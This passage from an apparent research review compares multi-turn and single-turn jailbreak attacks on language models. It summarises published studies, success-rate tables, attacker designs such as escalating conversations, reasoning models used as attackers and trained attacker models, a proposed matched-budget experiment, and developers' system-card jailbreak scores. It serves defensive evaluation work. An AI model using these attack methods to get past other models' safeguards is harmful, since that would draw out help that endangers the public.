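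Other automated attacks have also sometimes succeeded early in a conversation. In the Crescendo study, the program jailbroke 72 of 75 task-model combinations at least once, and in 13 of those the shortest successful conversation was one turn long. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran 15 automated conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. The sample is tiny, but the fourth case shows that later turns can matter. GPT-5.2 refused outright in round one and complied in round two, after the attacker had changed its approach.

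*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that its strongest automated method, which rewrites the request after a refusal, succeeded on 5.0% to 8.8% of goals, depending on the model, usually within the first one or two revisions. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it.

### Reasoning models as attackers

Tempest and the automated Crescendo both run the attacker model inside a program that deletes refusals or manages branches. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver removed most of that software. They gave four reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) a harmful goal and written instructions, then let each hold a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models. Repeating this for 70 goals produced 2,520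 conversations.

Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5. They were supposed to give a 5 only to detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. This standard is stricter than HarmBench's, which counts incompetent attempts as successes. The researchers also scored 100 of the replies themselves, and the judges' average scores closely matched theirs.

The paper reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 goals drew the top score in at least one conversation. Each goal was tried in 36 conversations, one for every pairing of attacker and target.

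Success rates varied widely by both target and attacker. The share of goals reached by at least one of the four attackers was 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 32.86% for Llama 3.1 70B, 34.29% for o4-mini, 61.43% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% of the goals on at least one target. Qwen3 235B reached only 12.86%, partly because it kept revealing its plans to the target or lost track of its role as the attacker. A low multi-turn success rate can therefore result from a weak attacker.

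Hagendorff and colleagues ran two control experiments. In the first, they sent the target models each goal directly in a single message. DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring replies most often, on 4.28% of goals, compared with 90% in the main experiment. This shows that the attackers were effective, but not that the extra turns were responsible, because the main experiment used four skilled attackers with ten messages each instead of one plain request.

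In the second control, the attacker was DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, with the same instructions. Across 90 conversations, four of the 900 replies it drew received the top score. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to high success rates. That may be true of their simple setup, but Zhou and Arel got high rates by building a search around Mixtral, which is also not a reasoning model. However, they tested older targets and used a different judge.

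These attacks still require human skill. The reasoning models appeared unable to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target, and the researchers had refined the full instructions through extensive testing. A person has to work out how to attack, but only once, and the program can then repeat the attack on any number of goals and models.

### Attackers trained against their targets

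*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not compare published multi-turn success rates because the studies' methods differ too much. Feng and colleagues largely avoid this problem by running a dozen attacks themselves on the same 159 HarmBench goals with the same final judge. Their October 2026 results include the newest closed models. The table gives the percentage of goals reached in one attempt by FlipAttack, which sends a single message, and by three multi-turn attacks.

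| Target | FlipAttack | Crescendo | X-Teaming | SEMA-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.2 | 43.4 | 52.8 | 80.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 8.8 | 47.2 | 17.0 | 80.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 5.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 38.4 |

The first three attacks use fixed, previously published methods. SEMA-Auto is a model with only 7 billion parameters that learns to attack by trial and error. The attacker used on GPT-4o was trained only against a small Llama model, but Feng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against each of the other four targets.

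Crescendo's success rate on OpenAI's closed models fell from 43.4% on GPT-4o to 9.4% on GPT-5.4 and 3.8% on GPT-6 Astra. The drop shows that published multi-turn attacks can also become less effective, and suggests that safety work has helped with more than single messages. The comparison covers only three models and can't separate better training from added filters, but the goals and the judge stayed the same.

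An attacker trained against the new model regains much of the lost success rate. SEMA-Auto's rate on GPT-6 Astra is ten times Crescendo's, and with ten attempts per goal it reached 91.8% on GPT-5.4 and 95.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures don't count the practice conversations, which used goals from AdvBench and required extensive access to each target. Counting only the final attempt understates the effort such an attack takes, much as Scale AI's half-hour limit left out what its testers had learned on earlier goals.

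Multi-turn success rates vary by attack as much as single-turn rates do. In Feng and colleagues' study, the success rates of conversational attacks on GPT-OSS 120B ranged from 1.3% for GOAT to 80.5% for SEMA-Auto. Using the target's replies did not guarantee a better result. SEMA, an earlier version of SEMA-Auto, writes all its messages in advance. After training against GPT-6 Astra, it achieved 26.4% of the goals, while TRACE, which uses the replies and had the same opportunity to train, achieved 3.8%.

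## Experiments that separate the number of turns from content and effort

A five-turn attack gives the attacker five chances to draw out a harmful reply, and many comparisons with single-turn attacks don't account for this. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. The paper attributes the difference to the attacker's adaptation and a gradual weakening of the target's defences. But if five single-turn attempts were independent and each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88% of the time, so the extra attempts alone could explain the whole difference.

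Moving from one message to a conversation usually changes the format, the content and the number of tries together. Let S(f, c, b) be the success rate in format *f* (one message or several) with content *c* and attempt budget *b*. Subscript *m* marks the content and budget of the multi-turn attack, and *s* those of the single-turn attack. The gap then splits into three parts:

Turns: S(several, c_m, b_m) − S(one, c_m, b_m)

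Content: S(one, c_m, b_m) − S(one, c_s, b_m)

Effort: S(one, c_s, b_m) − S(one, c_s, b_s)

The parts always add up to the gap, but their sizes depend on the order of the steps, because a retry helps more when the attacker has good prompts. Adaptive attacks also make turns and content hard to separate. In Crescendo, each message depends on the target's last reply, so the content doesn't exist until the conversation has happened. An experimenter can paste the finished conversation into one message, but the attacker has already used the conversation to work out what to write.

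### The same text in one message or several

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine et al., 2024) provides the cleanest test of format. Its dataset contains 4,136 harmful prompts, each of which can be sent in one message or as the same text split across several messages that look harmless individually. Each prompt hides the key words of a request behind a simple word code, because requests without the code almost never worked in early trials and would have produced too few successes to compare the two formats.

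The team tested 382 cases in both formats, spread across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and labelled the replies by hand. Single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and split messages 24.1%, a difference of about 12 cases if each counts equally.

The two formats differed more on individual models than on average. Of the prompts that jailbroke Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only when split across turns and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, a third of the successful prompts worked only as a single message, and none worked only when split. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that a developer who tests only one format will miss attacks that work in the other.

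However, they ran each prompt only once per format, and a model that answers with some randomness can disagree with itself. Suppose a prompt has the same chance *p* of success in either format. Among such prompts that succeed at least once in two runs, the share that succeeds exactly once is

2(1 − p) / (2 − p),

which is two thirds when p = 0.5. A large share of one-format successes is therefore weak evidence that format matters, and the direction of the imbalance tells more. The Opus percentages match 5 prompts against 1 out of 12, or 10 against 2 out of 24. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about 22% of the time, and one as uneven as 10 to 2 about 4% of the time. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge the problem of single runs, but doubt that chance explains everything, since several models lean clearly one way or the other.

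Splitting the text also made it harder to follow. Six of the eight models understood fewer requests when they were split, and GPT-4's share fell from 77.1% to 58.6%. Among requests that the models understood, the success rates were 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for split ones, which more than doubles the gap. However, these rates cover different sets of requests, because the models did not understand the same ones in both formats. Among prompts that a model understood both ways, most of the successes that occurred in only one format were still multi-turn. Splitting may thus weaken refusals while also confusing the model. If so, a more capable model would no longer be confused but would still refuse split requests less often. The sample is too small to establish this.

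The effect of format was reversed for the separate filters that some services place around a model. The team's own filter, built on GPT-4, let through 14.1% of the single-message attacks and none of the split ones. It blocked an attack if it flagged any of the messages, so each extra message was another chance to detect the attack. It also flagged 35.7% of harmless multi-turn prompts that contained alarming words.

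Gibbs and colleagues come close to isolating how much of the gap comes from the number of turns, because they keep the attacker's words and the number of attempts the same. The multi-turn version adds only the target's replies to the attacker's early messages. But their attacker follows a script and never escalates. They note that an attack like Crescendo is hard to test this way because it has no natural single-message form.

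### The same request with and without a history

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, tested something closer to escalation. They had GPT-5 fill in 1,500 five-message conversations, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive opinions. Each opens with harmless questions and ends with a harmful request. They sent every conversation to seven models, then sent the last message on its own. That message repeats the subject and the excuse for asking, so it makes sense without the earlier ones. The table gives success rates in percent and differences in percentage points.

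| Model | Illegal: with history | Illegal: without | Difference | Offensive: with history | Offensive: without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 33.5 | 0.7 | +32.8 | 97.4 | 88.0 | +9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 27.4 | +32.0 | 66.0 | 73.8 | −7.8 |
| GPT-5 | 43.9 | 28.9 | +15.0 | 84.6 | 78.8 | +5.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.1 | 11.6 | +12.5 | 68.2 | 78.8 | −10.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.4 | 11.8 | +2.6 | 80.8 | 71.2 | +9.6 |
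| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.7 | 0.1 | +1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2 | 1.3 | −1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With a thousand scenarios per cell, chance cannot explain the large differences for illegal activities. Extra attempts cannot explain them either, because the attacker followed a fixed script and made one harmful request per scenario in both conditions. This is the best evidence here against the view that multi-turn attacks succeed more often only because the attacker gets more attempts.

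However, conversation history lowered the jailbreak success rate on GPT-5 Mini for offensive content by 10.6 points, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two conditions do not overlap. If the number of turns alone weakened refusals, the effect should not reverse with the subject. This reversal is not visible in the published averages, where GPT-5 Mini's overall change is +0.95 points, the mean of a large rise and a large fall.

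The offensive-content figures are also less trustworthy. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was told to count a reply as a success if it contained quotation marks or double asterisks, because these were supposed to mark the article the attacker had requested. Chat models routinely use double asterisks for bold text. Kumarappan and Mujoo concede that the rule could inflate the rates, but they saw no material effect on the trends when they reviewed replies by hand. For illegal activities, the judge counted any actionable detail as a success, and one success printed in the paper is a list of common burglary tactics, such as watching when people are out.

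The reported agreement between the judge and human raters is 98.0%, with two missed jailbreaks and four false alarms. Those figures imply a sample of about 300 replies, and the reported precision implies that only about 34 of them (11%) were real jailbreaks. In the main results, about 31% of replies counted as successes, so the check may have included a larger share of easy refusals.

The larger limitation is that removing the history removes content as well as turns. Any of the text in the attacker's four earlier messages and the four replies might make the final request look more legitimate. Separating the two effects would have required putting the same text into a single message. The researchers also chose their templates after a long search for conversations that worked, so the single-turn condition received the final message of a conversation tuned for five turns. A message tuned to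 work alone might have done better.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) includes a small test of whether any earlier exchange is enough to weaken refusal. Its detector, which checks a model's internal activations for a refusal signal, fired on 93.0% of harmful requests sent alone and 89.5% of those that followed a harmless question on the same topic and the model's answer. One ordinary exchange therefore barely changed how often the detector fired, although the detector does not measure compliance and the test used only two turns rather than five.

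Kumarappan and Mujoo use their results to propose a defence called "pretext stripping", in which the safety system re-examines the last message without its history. The table suggests this would have limited effect, because GPT-5 complied with 28.9% of the illegal requests even when there was no history to strip. The check would also have little to detect if an attacker kept the last message vague and put the harmful details earlier.

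### Different messages for the same goals

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares formats on a much larger scale, using 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six messages that cover 2,665 harmful goals. A separate program, ADV-LLM, wrote one-message attacks on the same goals. The conversations succeeded more often, and their lead grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single messages had done worst, the increase at six turns reached 44.8%.

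The comparison that Song and colleagues take as proof that multi-turn testing matters favored the multi-turn conversations. For each goal, their generator wrote conversations of three different lengths. They tested these on several open models and accepted a new conversation only if at least 75% of the verdicts were successes. The single messages were not selected this way. A conversation that succeeds on its "first" attempt in the benchmark has therefore already passed a round of earlier attempts. They also chose the categories with the lowest single-turn success rates, which made an increase more likely because some of those rates were low by chance.

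A smaller test in the same paper avoids most of the selection. The researchers had the trained generators expand 50 harmful requests from another dataset, which were unlike the requests in their own. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Target | Original single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
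| Qwen3 8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

The gains are now between 3 and 13 points, and doubling the length adds little or, on Llama, reduces the gain. With 50 requests, a success rate of 8.0% is four successes. The longer conversations also drifted further from the original request, by the researchers' own measure of similarity. The formats still differ in more than length, because a generator trained to attack wrote the conversations while the single messages were unchanged. The test can therefore bound the combined effect of turns and content but can't separate the two.

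### How much extra tries add

*MultiBreak* is more informative about effort. Song and colleagues sent the same scripted conversations up to ten times and counted a goal as reached if any try worked. Only the randomness in the target's replies changed between tries, so the increase in success with repeated tries measures effort alone. They did the same with the human-written conversations in Scale AI's MHJ dataset. The table shows success rates in percent for the two pairings of judge and target in which the judge agreed best with human labels, after correcting for chance.

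| Conversations | Target | Judge | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBreak | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard | 68.2 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| MHJ | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard | 48.8 | 71.9 | 77.5 |
| MultiBreak | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o mini | 69.6 | 84.9 | 88.5 |
| MHJ | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o mini | 67.8 | 80.5 | 82.9 |

Allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the attack success rate by 15 to 29 percentage points, which is as large as many published gaps between single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Part of this increase may be judge error, since more attempts also produce more false positives.

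The same figures weaken the calculation about *AutoAdv*. If tries were independent and all goals equally hard, five tries with a 48.8% success rate each would have reached 96.5% of the goals on Llama. They reached 71.9%, because the attack almost never achieves some goals, even with retries. Five single messages at 35% each would therefore probably fall short of 88%, and extra tries may not explain all of *AutoAdv*'s advantage. The size of the unexplained part is unknown, because an attacker who rewords each try should gain more from retrying than one who repeats a script.

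In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of effort by cutting the budgets of five multi-turn attacks from as many as 50 exchanges per goal to 10. On GPT-4o, success rates fell by 34.0 points for ActorBreaker, 16.2 for XTeaming, 12.0 for Chain of Attack and 7.5 for Foot-in-the-Door. The two largest drops were for attacks that normally start again with a new plan. The smaller budget left ActorBreaker with one plan instead of five and XTeaming with one instead of ten. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack's success rate fell by 35.2 points.

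Crescendo is the exception, as its success rate on GPT-4o rose from 74.2% to 79.3% with fewer tries, presumably by chance, and changed little on the other models. The argument that multi-turn attacks succeed through extra effort therefore fits ActorBreaker's results much better than Crescendo's. However, the smaller budget still allowed ten exchanges, so most of Crescendo's successes may have come before that limit.

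### The same turn limit, different attackers

Zhang and colleagues next combined the small budget with a stricter standard that required three judges to agree on a success. The table compares these controlled rates, in percent, with each attack's success rate under its own judge and original budget.

| Attack | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, controlled | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
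| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 44.7 | 81.1 | 11.3 |
| XTeaming | 87.9 | 59.8 | 56.6 | 25.2 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 17.6 | 71.1 | 7.6 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 67.3 | 24.1 | 18.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 19.5 | 35.2 | 10.7 |

Crescendo rises in rank from fourth to first on GPT-4o and from last to second on GPT-5. All five attacks could use up to five turns in both settings, so the turn limit does not explain these changes.

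To find out what drives the remaining differences, the team replaced Crescendo's components one at a time with the corresponding parts of the other attacks. In their framework, one component of an attack writes the messages, another rewrites a message after a failure, and a third decides when to continue, retry or stop. The target was GPT-4o, with limits of five turns and 20 exchanges. Replacing the message writer lowered the success rate substantially, while changing the other two components had moderate effects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that message writing accounts for most of the variation.

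This points to content, but the swap changes the prompts' responsiveness as well as their quality. The two best message writers, Crescendo's and XTeaming's, both read the target's last reply before composing the next message, while the other three plan their messages in advance. A single message can't adapt to replies within a conversation. The team also tested on only one target and kept the best component at each stage before testing the next, so a different order or model might have changed how much each component appeared to contribute.

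A further experiment tested whether an attacker needs many distinct plans. It kept the rewriting and control rules fixed and compared repeated random runs of Crescendo's one general strategy with XTeaming runs that each used a different prepared strategy. Crescendo achieved most of its successes in the first few runs and XTeaming's success rate rose more slowly, but their rates were similar after 15 runs. Repeating one strategy therefore worked about as well as using many, which supports the importance of effort even among multi-turn attacks.

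The team then combined Crescendo's message writer with XTeaming's rewriting and control rules. The hybrid beat both original methods on 19 of 21 models. It reached 38.7% on GPT-5, against 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for XTeaming, and 65.4% on Qwen 3.5 Flash, against 28.3% and 23.3%. Crescendo alone did slightly better on the other two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing how the attacker handles failures can thus increase the success rate by 37 points without raising the turn limit.

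MT-JailBench has no single-turn condition, so the "most performance variation" that its abstract attributes to prompt generation is variation among multi-turn attacks. The result doesn't show that prompt quality explains the difference between one turn and five, but it makes that explanation more plausible, since differences in prompts and responsiveness are clearly large enough to account for it.

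### The case that turns matter less, and the replies

Two studies suggest that jailbreaks often don't need multiple turns. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that human jailbreak conversations stayed about as effective when condensed into single messages. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained multi-turn attacker that usually succeeded with its first message, much as the Tempest program did on the weakest models in Young's test.

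Both results suggest that content matters more than the number of turns, but they concern attacks that had already been developed. Scale AI's testers had needed conversations to find out what worked, and condensing their text afterwards doesn't remove that effort. Conversation may therefore help an attacker find a new attack, even though a known attack may not need several turns.

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) took successful jailbreak conversations, deleted one earlier exchange at a time, and had the target model answer the same final request again. The jailbreak still worked in 52.9% of cases, so the deleted exchange had been redundant. In the other 47.1%, the reply became safe. Some of those reversals may be chance, because the target could have answered differently even with nothing deleted. An exchange can also look redundant because another served the same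 purpose, and deleting both might have stopped the attack. In failed conversations, deleting an exchange made the jailbreak succeed 5.9% of the time, so earlier turns occasionally hindered the attack.

Their comparison of attacks comes closest to matching budgets, because they allowed the single-turn methods roughly as many calls to the target as the multi-turn ones. The table shows some of their success rates on HarmBench goals, in percent.

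| Attack | Format | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | One message | 34.6 | 35.2 | 3.1 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | One message | 45.9 | 34.0 | 2.5 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | One message | 71.1 | 46.5 | 3.8 |
| Crescendo | Several | 64.2 | 22.6 | 10.7 |
| ActorAttack | Several | 34.6 | 29.6 | 40.9 |

On Qwen and Llama, the best single-turn attack beat both multi-turn attacks, as expected if the multi-turn advantage comes from effort and disappears when attacks use similar numbers of calls. This was not the case on GPT-OSS 20B, where ActorAttack reached 40.9% and no single-turn attack reached 4%, with a similar pattern on two other lists of goals.

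GPT-OSS 20B is the most recent of the three models and the most resistant to single messages, so it may be the best guide to current systems. Safety training may have made such models resistant enough to single-message attacks that retrying them helps little. But Crescendo also uses multi-turn conversations and succeeded only 10.7% of the time, so a conversation was not enough without the right content. The comparison doesn't show how well ActorAttack's messages would have worked if condensed into one, because each row differs in method as well as format.

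He and colleagues also found that attacks on Qwen could recover after the target refused in the first two turns, whereas on GPT-OSS 20B an early refusal rarely led to success. On a model like GPT-OSS 20B, a turn that follows a refusal is therefore less useful to the attacker than a fresh start, so treating a five-turn conversation as five tries overstates the attacker's effort. A fair budget has to count calls without assuming they are equally useful.

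### What each comparison can attribute

| Comparison | What differs | Difference in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs and colleagues, whole or split text | Turns | +3.1 points on average |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo, with or without history | Turns and content | −1.1 to +32.8 points for illegal activities |
| Song and colleagues, 50 new requests | Turns and content | +3 to +13 points at 2–6 turns |
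| Song and colleagues, ten tries or one | Effort | +15 to +29 points in the four cases above |
| Zhang and colleagues, original or small budget | Effort | From no loss to a loss of 36 points |
| Zhang and colleagues, exchanged message writers | Content and responsiveness | Substantial on GPT-4o |

Effort has the strongest evidence of the three because researchers can vary it while keeping everything else the same. Content clearly matters, but no experiment here fully separates it from the attacker's ability to respond. The only estimate for turns alone is small, and it comes from an attack that cuts coded text into pieces, which differs greatly from escalation. The rows can't meaningfully be added together because they come from different models, goals and judges.

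The results are compatible with two explanations of how Crescendo works. One is that a target becomes more willing to write a harmful reply after writing several harmless ones. The other is that the attacker mainly learns from the replies how to phrase the request, and the same request would have worked in a new conversation. Under either explanation, Crescendo should beat a fixed prompt.

### A matched-budget comparison

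An experiment that could tell these accounts apart would use one attacker model, one target and one list of goals, and would allow 20 harmful or potentially harmful requests per goal in each of four conditions:

| Condition | What the target receives | Can the attacker learn from replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh messages | 20 single messages, each in a new conversation | Yes, between conversations |
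| Conversations | 20 messages, grouped into conversations of up to five turns | Yes, throughout |
| Pasted history | Each message from the conversations, sent alone with all the earlier text copied above it | No new learning |
| Warm-up | The fresh messages again, each after one harmless exchange | No new learning |

The fresh-message attacker must see all its earlier failures, as PAIR does, or the experiment would again compare an attacker that learns with one that does not. If it matches the conversational attacker after 20 requests, the multi-turn advantage was mostly due to effort. If the conversational attacker does better, the pasted-history condition helps to show why. If a pasted history works as well as the real conversation, the advantage comes from the text rather than the separate turns. If the real conversation works better, the target probably treats its own earlier replies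 differently from text a user has pasted in.

The warm-up condition tests whether any completed exchange lowers resistance. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this control. Its main experiment makes the same final request with no opening, after a harmless question on the topic, after a larger request that the model refuses, and after an unrelated request that it refuses. It covers nine models and 60 requests, with ten repeats of each combination, so it can separate the effect of an opening from ordinary variation between runs.

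For a fair result, the attacker needs equal practice in the fresh-message and conversation conditions, since a program developed for conversations will probably write poor single messages. The judge should see only the goal and the reply, so that it can't tell which condition produced the reply, and it should score the same number of replies in each condition. The researchers should also publish the success rate after 1, 5, 10 and 20 requests, because one attack may succeed more often after a few requests and another after many.

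If two conditions disagree on 30% of goals, an experimenter would need about 230 goals, somewhat more than HarmBench's usual 159, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Detecting a 5-point difference would take over 900. With 230 goals, the four conditions would require about 23,000 messages for one target, including the harmless openings. Young sent about 31,000 to test ten models. Human testers could work under the same two rules, one message per conversation or several, as Li and colleagues suggested in 2024, but at half an hour per goal, 230 goals would take 115 hours under each rule.

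## Developers' published refusal and jailbreak scores across releases

Showing that single-turn attacks have become less successful with each release requires running the same test on successive models. The most likely source of such results is the system card, a document in which a developer publishes a model's safety results at release. OpenAI's cards show steep improvements against known jailbreaks, but also a sharp reversal and a flat stretch. The company changed its tests so often that few scores can be tracked across more than three or four consecutive models. Anthropic's 2026 cards show little change.

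In 2024, developers' published safety scores hardly formed a series that could be followed across releases. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) described these results as narrow and idiosyncratic. According to a count it cites, only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Anthropic's results for Claude 3 Sonnet covered three of the five benchmarks that *HELM Safety* compared, but not HarmBench.

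### Known jailbreaks against OpenAI's models

In 2025, OpenAI reported jailbreak results on an adaptation of StrongReject, an academic benchmark. Testers insert a known jailbreak into a harmful request, and an automatic grader checks the model's reply against OpenAI's policies. The published score is the share of safe replies, so the attack success rate is 100% minus that score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had results similar to those of two earlier models, o3 and GPT-4o, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so results on this test had not clearly improved in more than a year.

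OpenAI divides GPT-5 into fast models, later called Instant, and Thinking models, which reason before they answer, so trends have to be traced separately for each. The table gives safe-response rates in percent from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and from its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which was published a month later and covers GPT-5.2.

| Model | November 2025 card | December 2025 card, filtered test |
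|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 68.3 | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | 87.8 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 97.4 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 96.7 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | – | 97.5 |

The attack success rate for OpenAI's Instant models fell from 31.7% to 2.4% in three months, then rose to 12.2% with the next release. More than half of the fall came from an October update to GPT-5 Instant, before GPT-5.1 was released. OpenAI investigated the rise and attributed part of it to grader errors and the rest to an apparent regression on requests for illicit help. The rate for the Thinking models stayed between 2.5% and 4.1%, with no clear trend.

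The December test also used a smaller set of prompts. OpenAI had removed those on which all its models, including GPT-4o, were consistently safe, because the original set was "highly saturated". If a model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the tester drops 800 that every model passes, the failure rate rises from 2% to 10%, although the model is the same. The smaller set distinguishes better between models, but it can't detect a new model's failures on the removed prompts.

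Removing easy prompts should have lowered the scores of GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5.1 Instant, yet both scores are the same in the two cards. Either OpenAI reused the November figures, or it had already filtered the set in November without saying so. If it reused the figures, the fall from 97.6% to 87.8% overstates the regression because the two scores come from different tests.

OpenAI stopped reporting StrongReject with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again included a static jailbreak test, with new prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity harms. Attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, generated the prompts after being instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra refused at high rates, while GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often. OpenAI reports that on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%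 of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the attack success rate fell from 41% to 8.5%.

Part of such a difference comes from how the testers chose the prompts, and OpenAI describes the older models' lower scores as expected. Suppose two models each fail on a random 20% of candidate prompts. If testers keep only the prompts that broke the first model, it scores 0% and the second scores 80%. Half of the prompts in each of the Astra card's static tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. This guards against Astra having only learned one attacker's patterns, but an attacker aimed at older models still favours the new one.

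### Difficult requests from real use

OpenAI tests responses to harmful requests separately, on its Production Benchmarks. These are conversations modelled on hard cases from real use, which OpenAI introduced after its earlier tests became saturated. It built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the scores don't estimate how often ordinary users see a harmful reply.

The benchmarks also include multi-turn conversations. OpenAI describes its offline evaluations as typically very long conversations that already contain undesired replies from past models. The model under test writes only the last reply, and no one follows up. This history may weaken refusals, but it is fixed in advance, like a list of single prompts.

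The next table gives safe-response rates, in percent, for two categories from four cards covering the Thinking models and their successor, GPT-5.5. The later rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5.

| Category and card | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, November 2025 | 81.5 | 74.7 | – | – | – |
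| Harassment, December 2025 | – | 74.9 | 85.9 | – | – |
| Harassment, March 2026 | – | 70.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 | – |
| Harassment, April 2026 | – | 70.6 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| Violence, November 2025 | 94.6 | 93.0 | – | – | – |
| Violence, December 2025 | – | 93.0 | 95.3 | – | – |
| Violence, March 2026 | – | 85.5 | 90.9 | 83.1 | – |
| Violence, April 2026 | – | 80.0 | 87.7 | 83.1 | 84.6 |

GPT-5.1's score for violence dropped from 93.0% to 80.0% between November and April, a larger change than any between two successive releases within a row. OpenAI says that it compares against the latest versions of earlier models and that results vary somewhat between runs, so the model, the test or both may have changed. Violence scores taken from each model's own launch card fall from 94.6% for GPT-5 to 84.6% for GPT-5.5, probably because the test became harder.

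Within the April rows, scores improve from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and then level off. These rows may combine different runs, because GPT-5.4's figures are the same in March and April while the two older models' violence scores changed. On non-violent illicit requests, by contrast, scores in the March card kept rising, from 83.7% to 92.3% to 100%. For hate, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8%, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI attributed the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow, and judged the two models on par overall.

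### OpenAI's multi-turn tests

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced StrongReject with a multi-turn test in which attackers probe, adapt and escalate, using strategies derived from red-teaming exercises. OpenAI reports a "worst-case defender success rate", in which the model passes only if none of *n* attacks draws out unsafe help. If attempts are independent, a model that resists 99% of individual attacks would pass 90% of the time at ten attempts and 37% at a hundred. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.5 Instant card that the grader must also be very accurate when *n* is large, since a single false alarm turns a pass into a failure.

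On this test, OpenAI found a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. In September it reported that Astra also did better than earlier models against multi-turn attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. These results agree with the fall in Crescendo's success rate on OpenAI's models in Feng and colleagues' study, and they suggest that multi-turn attacks work less well than they used to.

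These scores don't show a trend. The first comparison covers three models released within four months. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a multi-turn series long enough to show whether success rates are falling steadily.

The GPT-5.4 card reports another multi-turn series, from conversations with simulated users on sensitive subjects. For self-harm, the safe rate rose from 90.4% for GPT-5.1 to 95.5% for GPT-5.2 and 97.7% for GPT-5.4. For mental health, it rose from 75.3% to 97.5% and 98.5%. The simulated users are adversarial and react to the model, but the score counts individual messages rather than conversations. A jailbreak rate that counts whole conversations could therefore be far higher for the same model. If a conversation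 contained 20 replies, each with an independent 97.7% chance of being safe, about 37% of conversations would include a violation.

### Where OpenAI's series breaks

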